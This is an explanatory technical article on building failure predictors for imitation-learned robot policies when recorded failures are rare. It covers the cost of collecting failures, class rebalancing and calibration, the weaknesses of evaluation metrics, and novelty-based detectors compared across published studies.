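# Training robot failure predictors when real failures are scarce or dangerous

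## What a failure predictor does and why failures are costly to collect

A failure predictor is a program that monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm when the task is likely to fail. It is mainly used on robots whose control programs come from machine learning. These programs can fold laundry or pack parcels, which most hand-written routines could not do, but they also fail unexpectedly, and a person who is alerted early enough can often still save the task. The obvious way to build a failure predictor is to train it on recorded failures, but there are hardly any.

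*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways in which a single trained control program failed to make a robot arm pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. The gripper never picked up the nut, dropped it early in the attempt or dropped it late. In the other three failures, the nut landed on the peg tilted upward, tilted downward or slightly askew. In the paper's simulated tests, a program of this kind succeeded in about 90% of 1,000 attempts, so these six outcomes together made up the remaining 10%.

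A robot's control program, called a policy, turns camera images and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, into actions. The policies discussed here come from imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy human demonstrations. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success or failure. Most current policies output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes only the first part of the chunk before the policy takes in new images and outputs another. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model, a large policy that follows written instructions across many tasks. Each of its chunks has 10 steps, and the robot executes the first 8.

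Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, define the predictor's job precisely. Each time the policy plans, the predictor receives all the observations and action chunks so far. It outputs 1 if it predicts that the policy, left to carry on, would not finish the task within the time limit, and 0 otherwise. The first 1 is the alarm. An alarm in a rollout that would have succeeded is a false alarm, and a failed rollout with no alarm is a miss. Xu and colleagues use almost the same formula but call it failure detection, and in their example the alarm comes after the robot has failed to grasp an object. The timing matters because someone can use an early alarm to prevent the failure, but after the failure they may only be able to clean up.

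After an alarm, the robot can stop, switch to a safe fallback or hand control to a person (a human takeover). Takeovers work well when somebody is there to make them. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised every rollout on three real tasks and stepped in when the policy failed. Human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 rollouts, though the operator could not correct some mistakes, such as an object knocked off the table. But this arrangement requires one person per robot. *ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with shared human control so that one person can oversee several robots. A predictor is especially useful in this setting, provided it does not alert the person too often or too late.

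### How a policy turns noise into actions

Many of these policies are generative, meaning that they draw an action chunk at random from a learned range of plausible chunks. They are designed this way because human demonstrations of the same task differ. If people pass an obstacle on the left in one recording and on the right in another, a network that averaged the two would steer straight into it. Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this averaging by starting from random noise, and many of the warning signs researchers have tried depend on how the policies turn that noise into actions.

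To train a diffusion policy, engineers take a chunk from a demonstration and add random noise to its numbers. The network receives the noisy chunk, the noise level and the current observation, and it learns to estimate the noise that went in. Training covers every level, from a slight blur to pure static. At run time the process goes backwards:

1. The program fills a chunk-shaped array with pure random noise.
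2. The network, given the current observation, estimates the noise in the array.
3. The program removes part of that estimate and passes the result back to the network.
4. After a set number of rounds, what remains is a usable action chunk.

In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. A straight line runs from a random noise array *z* to a demonstrated chunk *a*. Each point on the line is a mixture *x* = (1 − *s*)*z* + *sa*, where *s* is between 0 and 1, and the velocity along the line is *a* − *z*. The network learns to predict this velocity from *x*, *s* and the observation. To produce an action, the program draws fresh noise and moves it in *K* small steps, each time adding 1/*K* of the predicted velocity, until *s* reaches 1. This usually takes fewer steps than diffusion. Because of this gap, Xu and colleagues tested their diffusion policies on 125 simulated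 rollouts of a task and their flow policies on 1,000.

Because each chunk begins with fresh noise, the same camera image can yield a different chunk on every draw. A monitoring program can draw many chunks for one moment and compare them, or read the noise estimates and velocities produced during generation. It cannot directly read a chunk's likelihood, which Römer and colleagues point out is unknown for diffusion and flow policies. They also caution against treating disagreement between chunks alone as a sign that the policy is uncertain, since half the chunks may go left around an obstacle and half right, and both routes may be fine.

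### Why recorded failures are scarce

The demonstrations used to train a robot policy contain few failures, because the people recording them are trying to succeed and engineers discard most of the failures that do occur. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,535 episodes, about 10 hours, of a robot putting accessory bags into cardboard boxes at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. The researchers reviewed the episodes by hand after each round of collection and removed the faulty ones, which made up less than 5%. *Imagining Recovery* likewise discarded every recording that failed a quality check, so its policy's training data contained no collisions or displaced objects. This filtering keeps a policy from learning to copy mistakes, but it also removes examples that a failure predictor needs.

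The next option is to run the finished policy and wait for failures. If it fails in a share *p* of its rollouts, collecting *n* failures takes *n*/*p* rollouts on average. In one simulated task in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, moving a drink can from one bin to another, the policy had a success rate of 98%. At a 2% failure rate, 50 failures take about 2,500 rollouts, with a standard deviation of about 350. At one minute per rollout, the time limit in the Siemens tests, that is about 42 hours of robot time, not counting the time to reset the table. The data would then contain 50 failures and 2,450 successes, an imbalance that itself distorts training. Collection also takes longer as the policy improves. At a 1% failure rate, 50 failures take about 83 hours.

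Real evaluations move at about this pace. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models on physical robots, needed over 20 hours for about 800 rollouts of 90 seconds each. It ran each policy only once on each task variant because time was limited.

Few companies publish failure rates from working robots. *Stow* (2025) gives the fullest count, for an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric shelves in a live warehouse. People checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts. The robot succeeded in 85.86% of them. In 9.31% it failed to insert the item but kept hold of it, and 4.83% ended in a defect, most often an item on the floor. Goods were damaged in 0.24% of attempts. Failures in general are therefore common, at about one attempt in seven, but collecting 50 cases of damage would take around 20,000 attempts. The robot's motions are engineered, so its failure rates may differ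 from those of a diffusion or flow policy.

The public figures for learned policies are not measured failure rates. Physical Intelligence (2026), which builds general-purpose robot policies, cites 96.4% autonomy over a full shift of packing customer orders, with remote staff taking over when the policy had trouble. That figure describes how much the robot did alone, and one takeover may prevent several failures or none. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives a target of more than 99% correct placements per shift, but no achieved rate. At the plant's required 84-second cycle, a robot at exactly 99% would fail about four times in a ten-hour shift.

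Provoking failures would be quicker than waiting for them, but it can break things or hurt someone. Römer and colleagues cite danger to the robot and its surroundings as a main reason why failure examples are often impossible to produce. Ordinary operation also causes damage. In *Stow*'s warehouse data, items hitting the floor caused more than a quarter of the damage, and books were damaged when their pages caught on a neighbouring object and folded back.

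Staged failures may also be unrepresentative. Zhu and colleagues recorded 242 episodes of a robot recovering from bad situations, such as a failed grasp, after a person had deliberately steered it into them. They concede that these situations may not match the ones the policy gets into. Such a mismatch would be serious for a failure predictor, because it would learn to recognise what a human operator thinks a mistake looks like.

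Each attempt also needs a reset and a label. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured this overhead on a small home-built arm, with one policy that moves a cube from the table to a tray and another that brings it back. This removes most manual resets, but a person still has to step in when a failure knocks the cube out of reach. Failures also take longer than successes. In the first ten-minute session, successful attempts lasted 18 to 40 seconds, while failed ones generally ran on towards the limit of about 48 seconds. Five of the eleven attempts failed, and they took up 56% of the execution time. In later sessions, failures took up 27% under one scheduling rule and 36% under another. These figures come from one cheap arm and under an hour of data, but the cause is general, because a robot can stop once it succeeds but often carries on until time runs out when it is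 failing.

Automatic labelling was fiddly even for one cube and one tray. Because of the camera's perspective, the centre of a cube in the tray appeared outside the tray's outline. A cube in mid-air could appear to be inside the tray, so the program had to wait until the cube had stayed still for 15 frames. The arm also blocked the view at the moment of release. Labels of this kind cover only the outcome. Someone usually has to go through the video to mark the failure onset, the moment when things start to go wrong.

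The last obstacle is variety, which spending more money does not solve. Zhu and colleagues sorted the failed episodes from their two hardest trials and found the bag's contents lying on top of the product in 65% of them, several bags grasped at once in 23%, an incomplete insertion in 15% and a poor grasp in 15%, with some episodes in more than one group. These percentages come from at most 60 attempts. Still, if they held, a collection of 50 failures would contain only seven or eight poor grasps, and those would include shallow scoops, unstable grips and grips on the wrong part of the bag. Kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen would be missing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that deployed robots will eventually run into situations that cause errors, however large and diverse their training data. Xu and colleagues add that a classifier trained on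 one set of failures may not recognise those in another.

The collected data also goes out of date. The warehouse robot in *Stow* has a learned model that estimates, before each attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed. To train the model, the engineers let the robot make riskier or random choices up to 5% of the time. The model raised the packing rate by about 7%, but the engineers had to keep collecting new data as the robot's behaviour changed.

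### What deliberate collection has cost

Some researchers have collected failures on purpose anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*, recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm tracing a path through coloured shapes on a flat surface. They replayed these with random detours, some harmless and some that made the task fail, and obtained 2,000 labelled trajectories in two hours with nobody supervising. Xu and colleagues cite this as evidence that the approach scales badly. The obstacle to scaling is the conditions the method needs rather than the time, since each trajectory took only 3.6 seconds. The arm held nothing that it could drop, a reset meant moving it back to a starting point, and a program could label each trajectory by checking which shapes the arm had crossed and in what order. When the same researchers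 had the arm scoop marbles from one bowl to another, they had no practical way to automate the reset, and people guided the arm through the failures by hand.

The best-known older case is *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017), which used a drone to collect crash data. The paper observes that human pilots never fly into obstacles they can avoid, so recordings of good flying contain no crashes. It also rejects crashing the drone by hand, because human intuition would bias the choice of crashes. Instead, the drone picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, returned to its starting point and tried again. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor places over 40 hours of flight, or roughly once every 12 or 13 seconds. The accelerometer marked each impact, so labeling the images took almost no human effort. Images from the start of a flight counted as safe,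 and images from just before the impact counted as unsafe.

A network trained on those images to judge whether flying straight ahead was safe then steered the drone through six test environments. On average, the drone flew about two to nine times as far before a collision as it did with a method based on estimated depth. Real failures are evidently useful training data. But the drone was a hobby model with a protective hull that was cheap to replace, so Gandhi and colleagues could treat the cost of a wreck as negligible. Few people could do the same with an industrial arm or a robot in someone's kitchen.

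Researchers who cannot collect thousands of real robot failures use three other sources of training data. The most common is successful rollouts alone, from which the predictor learns what good behavior looks like so that it can treat departures as a warning. Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues both take this approach. The second source is synthetic failures, which researchers make by altering demonstrations, running a simulator or generating video of things going wrong. The third is a small number of real failures, many of them from moments when a person had to take over.

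## How rare failures distort training and testing

Suppose a team records 1,000 rollouts of a robot policy and 20 of them fail. A classifier that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate but useless, because it misses every failure. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, give an older example from mammography, in which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, slightly less than the 97.68% from always predicting the more common class.

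Training pushes a classifier towards the same answer. Engineers usually train one by minimising the log loss, which penalises a predicted failure probability *p* by −ln *p* if the rollout failed and −ln(1 − *p*) if it succeeded. A network that outputs 0.5 for every rollout has an average penalty of 0.693. It can reduce this to 0.098 by always outputting 0.02, without using any images. Learning to tell failures from successes can then reduce the penalty by at most another 0.098. Networks also learn from small batches of examples, and a random batch of 64 rollouts from this collection contains 1.3 failures on average, with about 27% of batches containing none.

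Even a classifier that has learned something useful may not raise an alarm. If a loose grip raises the risk of failure from 2% to 30%, the correct output is 0.3, which is below an alarm threshold of 0.5. The easiest fix is to lower the threshold.

### Weighting, resampling and focal loss

The other standard remedies change the training rather than the data. Loss weighting multiplies the loss on each failed rollout, here by 49, so that the 20 failures count as much in total as the 980 successes.

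Resampling changes which rollouts the network trains on. Undersampling keeps the 20 failures and 20 random successes and discards the other 960. Oversampling keeps everything and uses each failure 49 times. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly train a failure predictor for vision-language-action models on batches of 32 failures and 32 successes. Their policies succeeded in 40% to 84% of rollouts, so failures were not especially scarce. With only 20 failures, every batch would have to repeat some.

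SMOTE, the method Intharah and colleagues survey, creates new examples instead of copying old ones. It takes a recorded failure *a*, picks another failure *b* from its nearest neighbours, and adds the point *a* + λ(*b* − *a*), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Focal loss also leaves the data unchanged, but it shrinks the penalty on examples the classifier already gets right. It multiplies each penalty by (1 − *q*)^γ, where *q* is the probability the classifier gives the correct outcome and γ is often 2. A success with *q* = 0.98 then keeps 0.04% of its penalty, and one with *q* = 0.5 keeps 25%. This stops hundreds of easy successes from dominating the total penalty. It doesn't favor failures as such, because a success and a failure with the same *q* are scaled by the same factor.

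None of these methods adds information about kinds of failure that nobody has recorded. If a kind is absent from the 20 recorded failures, there are no examples of it to copy or weight more heavily. A kind that accounts for 5% of all failures has a 36% chance of being missing from a sample of 20. SMOTE only creates points between two recorded failures, so it does not produce new kinds either, and its points may not correspond to anything real. For example, the point halfway between the camera images of a dropped nut and a nut tilted on its peg is a blend of two photographs. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, makes the same objection to interpolated laboratory values. It also warns that oversampling can cause overfitting, because the model trains on the same few cases repeatedly. A robot's network could similarly memorise the table and lighting in 20 videos.

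Rebalancing mostly moves the threshold. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets with six learning methods. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the 636 comparisons on the geometric mean of the shares of rare and common cases identified correctly, a measure that depends on the threshold. It did better in only 49.7% on a measure of ranking, the chance that a random rare case scores higher than a random common one. With two strong methods, random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the geometric mean.

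The evidence is mixed. Kovács (2019), whose benchmark the survey describes, found better average ranking with SMOTE for all four learning methods tried, none of which was a strong ensemble. All of this evidence comes from tabular data, and results may differ for robot video. Balanced batches may still be worth using because a network cannot learn about failures from batches that contain none.

### What rebalancing does to probabilities

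Rebalancing has a side effect: the classifier's outputs no longer mean what they appear to mean. Write *F* for failure, *S* for success and *x* for what the classifier observes. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

P(*F* | *x*) / P(*S* | *x*) = [P(*x* | *F*) / P(*x* | *S*)] × [P(*F*) / P(*S*)].

The first factor on the right measures how much more typical *x* is of failures than of successes. The second is the prior odds of failure, before observing *x*. In balanced training data the prior odds are 1, so an output of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, means that *x* is nine times as typical of failures as of successes. In the real collection the prior odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The correct odds are therefore 9/49, and the probability of failure is 9/58, or about 15.5%. The output would have to be 0.98 for the true probability of failure to be 50%.

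Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the general correction. If the share of failures is π₁ in training and π₂ in use, an output *p* becomes

*p*′ = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*), where *r* = π₂/π₁ and *s* = (1 − π₂)/(1 − π₁).

With π₁ = 0.5 and π₂ = 0.02, *r* is 0.04, *s* is 1.96 and an output of 0.9 again becomes 0.155.

The correction assumes that rebalancing changed only how common failures are. That holds for random undersampling but not for SMOTE, whose interpolated points also change what failures look like. When Liu applied the formula to gradient-boosting models after SMOTE, the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a new mapping from outputs to probabilities on held-back data cut it to 0.026. Fitting this mapping also requires failures. Liu held back 30% of the training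 data, which in the running example would leave 14 failures for training and 6 for the mapping.

Undersampling did the most harm in Liu's tests. On a dataset with 34 rare cases among 2,417, a ratio of about 70 to 1, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the small training set of about 50 cases that undersampling leaves, because a control model trained on a random sample of that size did equally badly. But the control sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having too little data from the effect of shifting the prior odds. The shift could account for most of the increase, because a classifier that learned nothing from balanced data would output about 0.5 for every case when the true rate is 1.4%.

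Class weights, by contrast, barely changed the calibration error on that dataset (0.008 to 0.009). Liu tested only ensembles of decision trees, though, so this result may not hold for neural networks. For a network that minimises the log loss, multiplying a failure's penalty by 49 has the same effect on the best possible output as showing the failure 49 times, so an output of 0.9 again corresponds to a 15.5% risk of failure. Focal loss distorts probabilities differently, and the formula above does not correct for it. With γ = 2, the output that minimises the expected penalty for a rollout with a 2% risk of failure is about 0.19.

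Clinical studies with much more data support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues (2024), as described by Intharah and colleagues, built 1,566 prediction models from four health databases. Random over- and undersampling generally did not improve how well the models ranked patients and led them to overestimate risk. *Tipping the Balance* reanalysed published prediction tasks and advises against routine rebalancing when the aim is an accurate probability.

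A failure predictor only has to rank rollouts correctly if engineers choose the alarm threshold from scores on past rollouts. It needs accurate probabilities if they set the threshold by weighing the harm of a failure against the burden of a human takeover. Suppose a failure is ten times as bad as a takeover, so an alarm is worthwhile when the risk of failure exceeds 10%. If 2% of real rollouts fail, a classifier trained on balanced classes outputs 0.845 at that risk, and a threshold of 0.1 would cause far too many alarms.

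### How many alarms are real

Even a predictor that ranks rollouts well can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Römer and colleagues report that, on average, their method catches 91% of failures and raises no alarm in 65% of successes. At those rates, a predictor would catch about 18 of the 20 failures in the 1,000 rollouts, but it would also raise an alarm in 35% of the 980 successes, or 343. An operator would have to answer 361 alarms, of which about one in 20 would be real.

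The share of alarms that are real is the precision. If π is the failure rate, it equals

π × (share of failures caught) / [π × (share of failures caught) + (1 − π) × (false alarm rate)].

With the same two rates, precision would be 72% for a policy that failed half the time, compared with 5% at a 2% failure rate. For half the alarms to be real while the predictor still caught 91% of failures, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 35% to about 1.9%. A policy that fails less often therefore needs a much better failure predictor, because otherwise a larger share of the alarms will be false.

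The calculation assumes that the two rates are the same in ordinary use as in the tests, but they may not be. Römer and colleagues provoked failures by changing, for example, block sizes and the position of a target, and a policy's everyday failures could be harder to spot. Successes in familiar conditions could also set off fewer false alarms.

### How little a small test shows

Suppose the predictor is tested on all 20 failures and catches every one. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this is (1 − *m*)²⁰, which is 5% when *m* is 13.9%. So at 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. With two misses in 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%.

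The false alarm rate is much easier to measure precisely than the miss rate, because successes are plentiful. A measured rate of 35% on 980 successes is accurate to within about three percentage points. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a team would need to test the predictor on 59 failures with no misses, and collecting that many failures would take about 2,950 rollouts at a 2% failure rate. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 failures, again with no misses, and nearly 15,000 rollouts.

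Failures used for training cannot also be used for a fair test. If the team splits its 20 failures equally between training and testing, a perfect score on the 10 test failures is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. Oversampling can hide this shortage of test data. If engineers copy each failure 49 times before splitting the data at random, copies of the same failure end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score well by memorising them. According to Intharah and colleagues, an estimated 37% of published applications of SMOTE, an oversampling method, resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They cite Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), who found more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the data were split first. Robot data can cause the same problem even without resampling, because neighbouring video frames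 are nearly identical. All frames from one rollout therefore belong in the same set.

Real-robot tests are small. Xu and colleagues used 50 rollouts in each hardware test, compared with 2,000 in simulation, and *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 80 for each policy. At a 2% failure rate, 50 rollouts would contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such tests would contain none. To get more failures, researchers test weaker policies or harder conditions. Xu and colleagues, for example, crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. The added failures let researchers measure a miss rate, but they also make precision look far better than it would be in a warehouse where the robot seldom fails.

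### What each metric hides

Papers condense these results into single numbers, and the choice of number can decide which predictor looks best. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. A classifier that never raises an alarm scores only 50%, but balanced accuracy doesn't show how a predictor's errors divide between missed failures and false alarms. Römer and colleagues also ran their method with a different threshold rule, which caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm on 84% of successes. Balanced accuracy stayed at 78%, but in the running example the operator would get 171 alarms instead of 361, and the predictor would miss between five and six failures instead of about two.

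Weighted accuracy should account for how common each outcome is, but two papers define it with opposite weights. Let β be the share of rollouts that succeed, here 98%. Park and colleagues give weight β to the share of successes that trigger no alarm and weight 1 − β to the share of failures detected. The sum equals ordinary accuracy, so a classifier that never raises an alarm scores 98%. Xu and colleagues' printed formula swaps the weights, so a predictor that raises an alarm in every rollout scores 98%.

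| Predictor, on 980 successes and 20 failures | Alarms (real ones) | Balanced accuracy | Weighted accuracy, Park and colleagues | Weighted accuracy, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 (0) | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Always raises an alarm | 1,000 (20) | 50% | 2% | 98% |
| Catches 91%, leaves 65% of successes alone | 361 (18) | 78% | 65.5% | 90.5% |
| Catches 72%, leaves 84% of successes alone | 171 (14) | 78% | 83.8% | 72.2% |

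The two formulas rank the last two predictors in opposite orders. Xu and colleagues describe the metric as how well a method matches the true mix of successes and failures. That description fits the other formula better than their own, so the printed version may be a mistake. Until someone checks the code, it isn't safe to compare weighted accuracies between the two papers.

The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all thresholds. Researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall (the share of failures caught), and measure the area beneath the curve. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and random scores give an area close to the failure rate. An area of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for a policy that fails half the time, but far better than chance for one that fails in 2% of rollouts. The area doesn't show whether anyone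 could choose a good threshold in advance or when the alarm comes.

The timing of alarms matters too. If every failure runs to the time limit, as many do, and every success is over by 60% of it, a timer set to that point has a balanced accuracy of 100% without predicting anything. Detection time, the moment of the first alarm, is meant to show when alarms come late, but on its own it gives the best score to a predictor that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout. Römer and colleagues calculate it as a fraction of the rollout and average it only over failures that the predictor caught, which can make a better predictor look slower. For example, a predictor that catches one failure at 10% of the rollout and misses another has a detection time of 0.1, while one that catches the first at 10% and the second at 90% has a detection time of 0.5.

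Time-weighted accuracy measures both correctness and promptness. Römer and colleagues introduced it as timestep-wise accuracy, and Park and colleagues use the same idea. A failure caught at a fraction *t* of the rollout gets a credit of 1 − *t*, and a missed failure gets zero. The metric averages the mean credit over all failures with the share of successes that trigger no alarm. A predictor that catches every failure halfway through therefore gets the same score on failures, 0.5, as one that catches half of them at the start. The metric also ignores when the failure begins. If failures always begin at 60% of the rollout, a flawless predictor that reacts at that moment scores 0.70. The timer gets the same score, and an earlier alarm would score higher even if it were a lucky guess. Park and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between the alarm and the annotated onset, though alarms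 that are too early can cancel out ones that are too late when the gaps are averaged.

Seligmann and colleagues propose a metric that needs neither a fixed threshold nor an onset label. They call it AUCPDT, the area under the penalised detection time curve, and calculate it as follows:

1. For a given threshold, each failed rollout gets the time of its first alarm as a fraction of the rollout, or 1 if there is no alarm. The average is the penalised detection time.
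2. They repeat this for every threshold and discard those for which another threshold offers an equal or better combination of precision and detection time.
3. They plot the penalised detection time against precision and take the area from a precision equal to the test's failure rate up to a precision of 1. Lower is better.

Counting a miss as 1 means that a predictor no longer benefits from ignoring difficult failures, and one that raises alarms everywhere gains nothing because its precision never rises above the failure rate. But the result depends on the test set because of where the area starts. A predictor with no useful signal gets an area of 0.98 when 2% of rollouts fail and only 0.5 when half of them do, so a lower AUCPDT on one task than on another may just mean that the policy failed more often. The area also weights all precision levels equally, including those at which an operator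 would have switched the alarm off.

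## Novelty scores fitted to successful rollouts

A predictor trained only on successful rollouts needs a novelty score, a number that measures how poorly a new observation fits those rollouts. Researchers call observations unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD).

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. An encoder, often the image network inside the policy, turns each camera frame into a list of numbers called features. Engineers usually append the robot's own state, such as its gripper opening.
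2. They fit a model to the features from successful demonstrations or rollouts.
3. While the robot works, a program scores each new observation by how badly it fits the model.
4. A score above a threshold raises an alarm. Engineers set the threshold from further successes, often with conformal prediction, which limits the share of successes that trigger an alarm.

The methods differ mainly in the second step.

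### Distance from past successes

The simplest model is the stored data itself. If *x* is the feature vector of a new observation and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are those from past successes, the nearest-neighbour score is

*s*(*x*) = minᵢ ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖.

This treats every feature alike, so one that varies a lot for harmless reasons, such as the lighting, can drown out one that hardly varies at all. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It uses the mean μ of the stored features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

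*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

Suppose there are only two features, the height of the gripper and the height of the object it is carrying. At a certain point in successful rollouts, both average 20 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and their correlation is 0.9. Σ then has 4 on its diagonal and 3.6 off it. If the gripper is *a* cm and the object *b* cm above average,

*d*² = (4*a*² − 7.2*ab* + 4*b*²) / 3.04.

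If the heights follow a normal distribution, about 5% of successful moments have a *d*² above 6, which makes 6 a plausible threshold.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *d*² | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper and object both 3 cm high | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | No |
| Gripper 3 cm high, object 3 cm low because it is slipping out | 3 | −3 | 45 | Yes |
| Both 8 cm high because the robot made a harmless higher lift | 8 | 8 | 16.8 | Yes |
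| Object has slipped 1 cm in the gripper | 0 | −1 | 1.3 | No |

The slipping object is no further from the average in straight-line distance than the object held 3 cm high, but its score is 19 times as large because a held object normally moves with the gripper. The harmless lift wrongly raises an alarm, and the 1 cm slip raises none even though it could make the object miss its target.

Real feature vectors are much longer. Xu and colleagues used 274 numbers per observation for the simulated square-nut task and 6,732 for a real spill-wiping task. A covariance matrix for 6,732 features has about 22.7 million distinct entries, far more than can be estimated from a normal set of demonstrations. One shortcut is to keep only the variance of each feature and ignore the correlations. In the example above, both of the 3 cm cases would then score 4.5, so the score would not distinguish the slipping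 object from the one held securely.

Another shortcut is to compress the features first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the successful observations vary most, and k-means clustering then sorts the compressed observations into groups, each with a centre. A new observation's score is its distance to the nearest centre after the same compression. Xu and colleagues used 64 centres. The method takes little compute, but it can miss a failure that shows up in a direction PCA discarded because successes hardly varied along it.

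### Scores from trained networks

Random network distillation (RND) starts with a network *g* whose weights are random and stay fixed. Engineers train a second network *h* to reproduce the outputs of *g* on data from successes. The score is the copying error,

*s*(*x*) = ‖*g*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖².

The outputs of *g* have no meaning in themselves, but *h* has been trained to copy them only on familiar data, so it usually copies them less accurately on other data. In Xu and colleagues' version, *x* includes the proposed action chunk as well as the observation.

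Their own score, logpZO, uses flow matching, but the flow runs from an observation to noise instead of from noise to an action. A network *f* therefore learns to predict the velocity *z* − *x* from the mixture *x* + *s*(*z* − *x*), where *x* is an observation and *z* is random noise. A new observation then takes one full step along the flow:

*ẑ* = *x* + *f*(*x*, 0), with score ‖*ẑ*‖².

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should map to a typical noise sample, and long vectors are improbable under the noise, so a large ‖*ẑ*‖² indicates an unfamiliar observation. However, taking a single step changes what the score measures. At *s* = 0 the mixture is just *x* and contains no noise. If training pairs observations with noise at random, the best prediction is the average of *z* − *x*, which is −*x* because the noise averages zero. With a perfectly trained network, the step would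 therefore map every familiar observation to zero. The score is then the error of a network that has learned to output −*x* on successes, and it works for much the same reason as RND.

The same flow can also give the probability density of the observation itself, a score called lopO. Computing it requires adding up how much the flow spreads or squeezes nearby points along the whole path, which is hard to estimate with hundreds of features.

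### Nine scores compared

Xu and colleagues tested these four scores and five others in a framework called FAIL-Detect.

| Score | What it uses | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | One flow step ends far from zero |
| lopO | Observation | The flow assigns a low probability density |
| PCA with k-means | Observation | The nearest of 64 centres is far away |
| RND | Observation and actions | The trained network copies the fixed one badly |
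| CFM | Observation | The path from observation to noise is curved |
| NatPN | Observation | A network is unsure which of 64 groups the observation belongs to |
| DER | Observation and actions | A network is unsure which actions fit the observation |
| SPARC | Actions | The planned motion is jerky |
| STAC | Actions | Successive action chunks disagree |

The four simulated tasks were putting a square nut on its peg, moving a drink can between bins, assembling a frame from several parts, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. In half the simulated tests, the researchers raised one camera by 10 cm shortly after the start, as if someone had bumped it. A real two-armed robot had two tasks. In one it folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table, and in the other it stood up a fallen cup and wiped up the spill. In these real tests, the researchers pulled the towel out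 of place after the first fold, used the crumpled towel and spatula mentioned earlier, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one.

The headline results are average balanced accuracies of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use the best novelty score in each case, chosen after the results were known. Someone installing a failure predictor has to choose one score beforehand and would probably get lower accuracy.

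Picking the best score after the test also tends to overstate its accuracy, because the winner may be partly lucky, especially in small tests. STAC was too slow for the real robot, so only eight scores were compared on it, and half of those comparisons used only 20 test rollouts. If all eight scores had a true balanced accuracy of 65% and made independent errors, the best of them would average about 80% on a test with 10 failures and 10 successes. The real inflation is smaller because the scores are computed on the same rollouts and tend to make the same mistakes. Luck matters much less in the simulated tests, which used 1,000 or 2,000 rollouts each, but it would still be hard to know in advance which score suits a task.

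The rankings are more informative about single scores. In 16 simulation comparisons, covering eight settings with two accuracy measures each, logpZO ranked in the top three 11 times, RND 10 times, STAC nine times and PCA with k-means three times. logpZO came first most often, but its lead was mainly in weighted accuracy, while RND did well in balanced accuracy. If the researchers calculated weighted accuracy with their printed formula, which favours catching failures when most rollouts succeed, logpZO's lead may partly come from raising alarms more easily. On the real robot, logpZO ranked in the top three in nine of 12 comparisons and came first in seven.

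Many of the alarms made sense to a human observer. For example, the score jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper and when the hammer fell during the handover. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes followed simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, more closely than they followed the images. Such a score could detect that the gripper has closed on nothing, but it would be little help in detecting that the gripper has released a nut slightly askew on its peg.

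In *RAFAIL*, Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) later tested the scores without picking the best one for each task. They recorded 178 rollouts of a real arm placing an object in a bowl, standing up a cup and pouring a ball from a cup. They moved objects around and put unrelated ones in the background, and 135 of the rollouts failed. Over all three tasks, balanced accuracy was 51% to 56% for logpZO, 54% to 58% for RND and 53% to 60% for PCA with k-means, where 50% is chance.

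The ranges come from two ways of condensing the policy's features into a single vector. This policy keeps separate features for many points in the scene, so the researchers had to take either the average or the maximum across points. Condensing the features may have put the older scores at a disadvantage, and each task had only 12 demonstrations. With the maximum, both logpZO and RND raised an alarm in all 60 rollouts of the cup-standing task, including the 18 successes.

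### Scoring the robot's next observation

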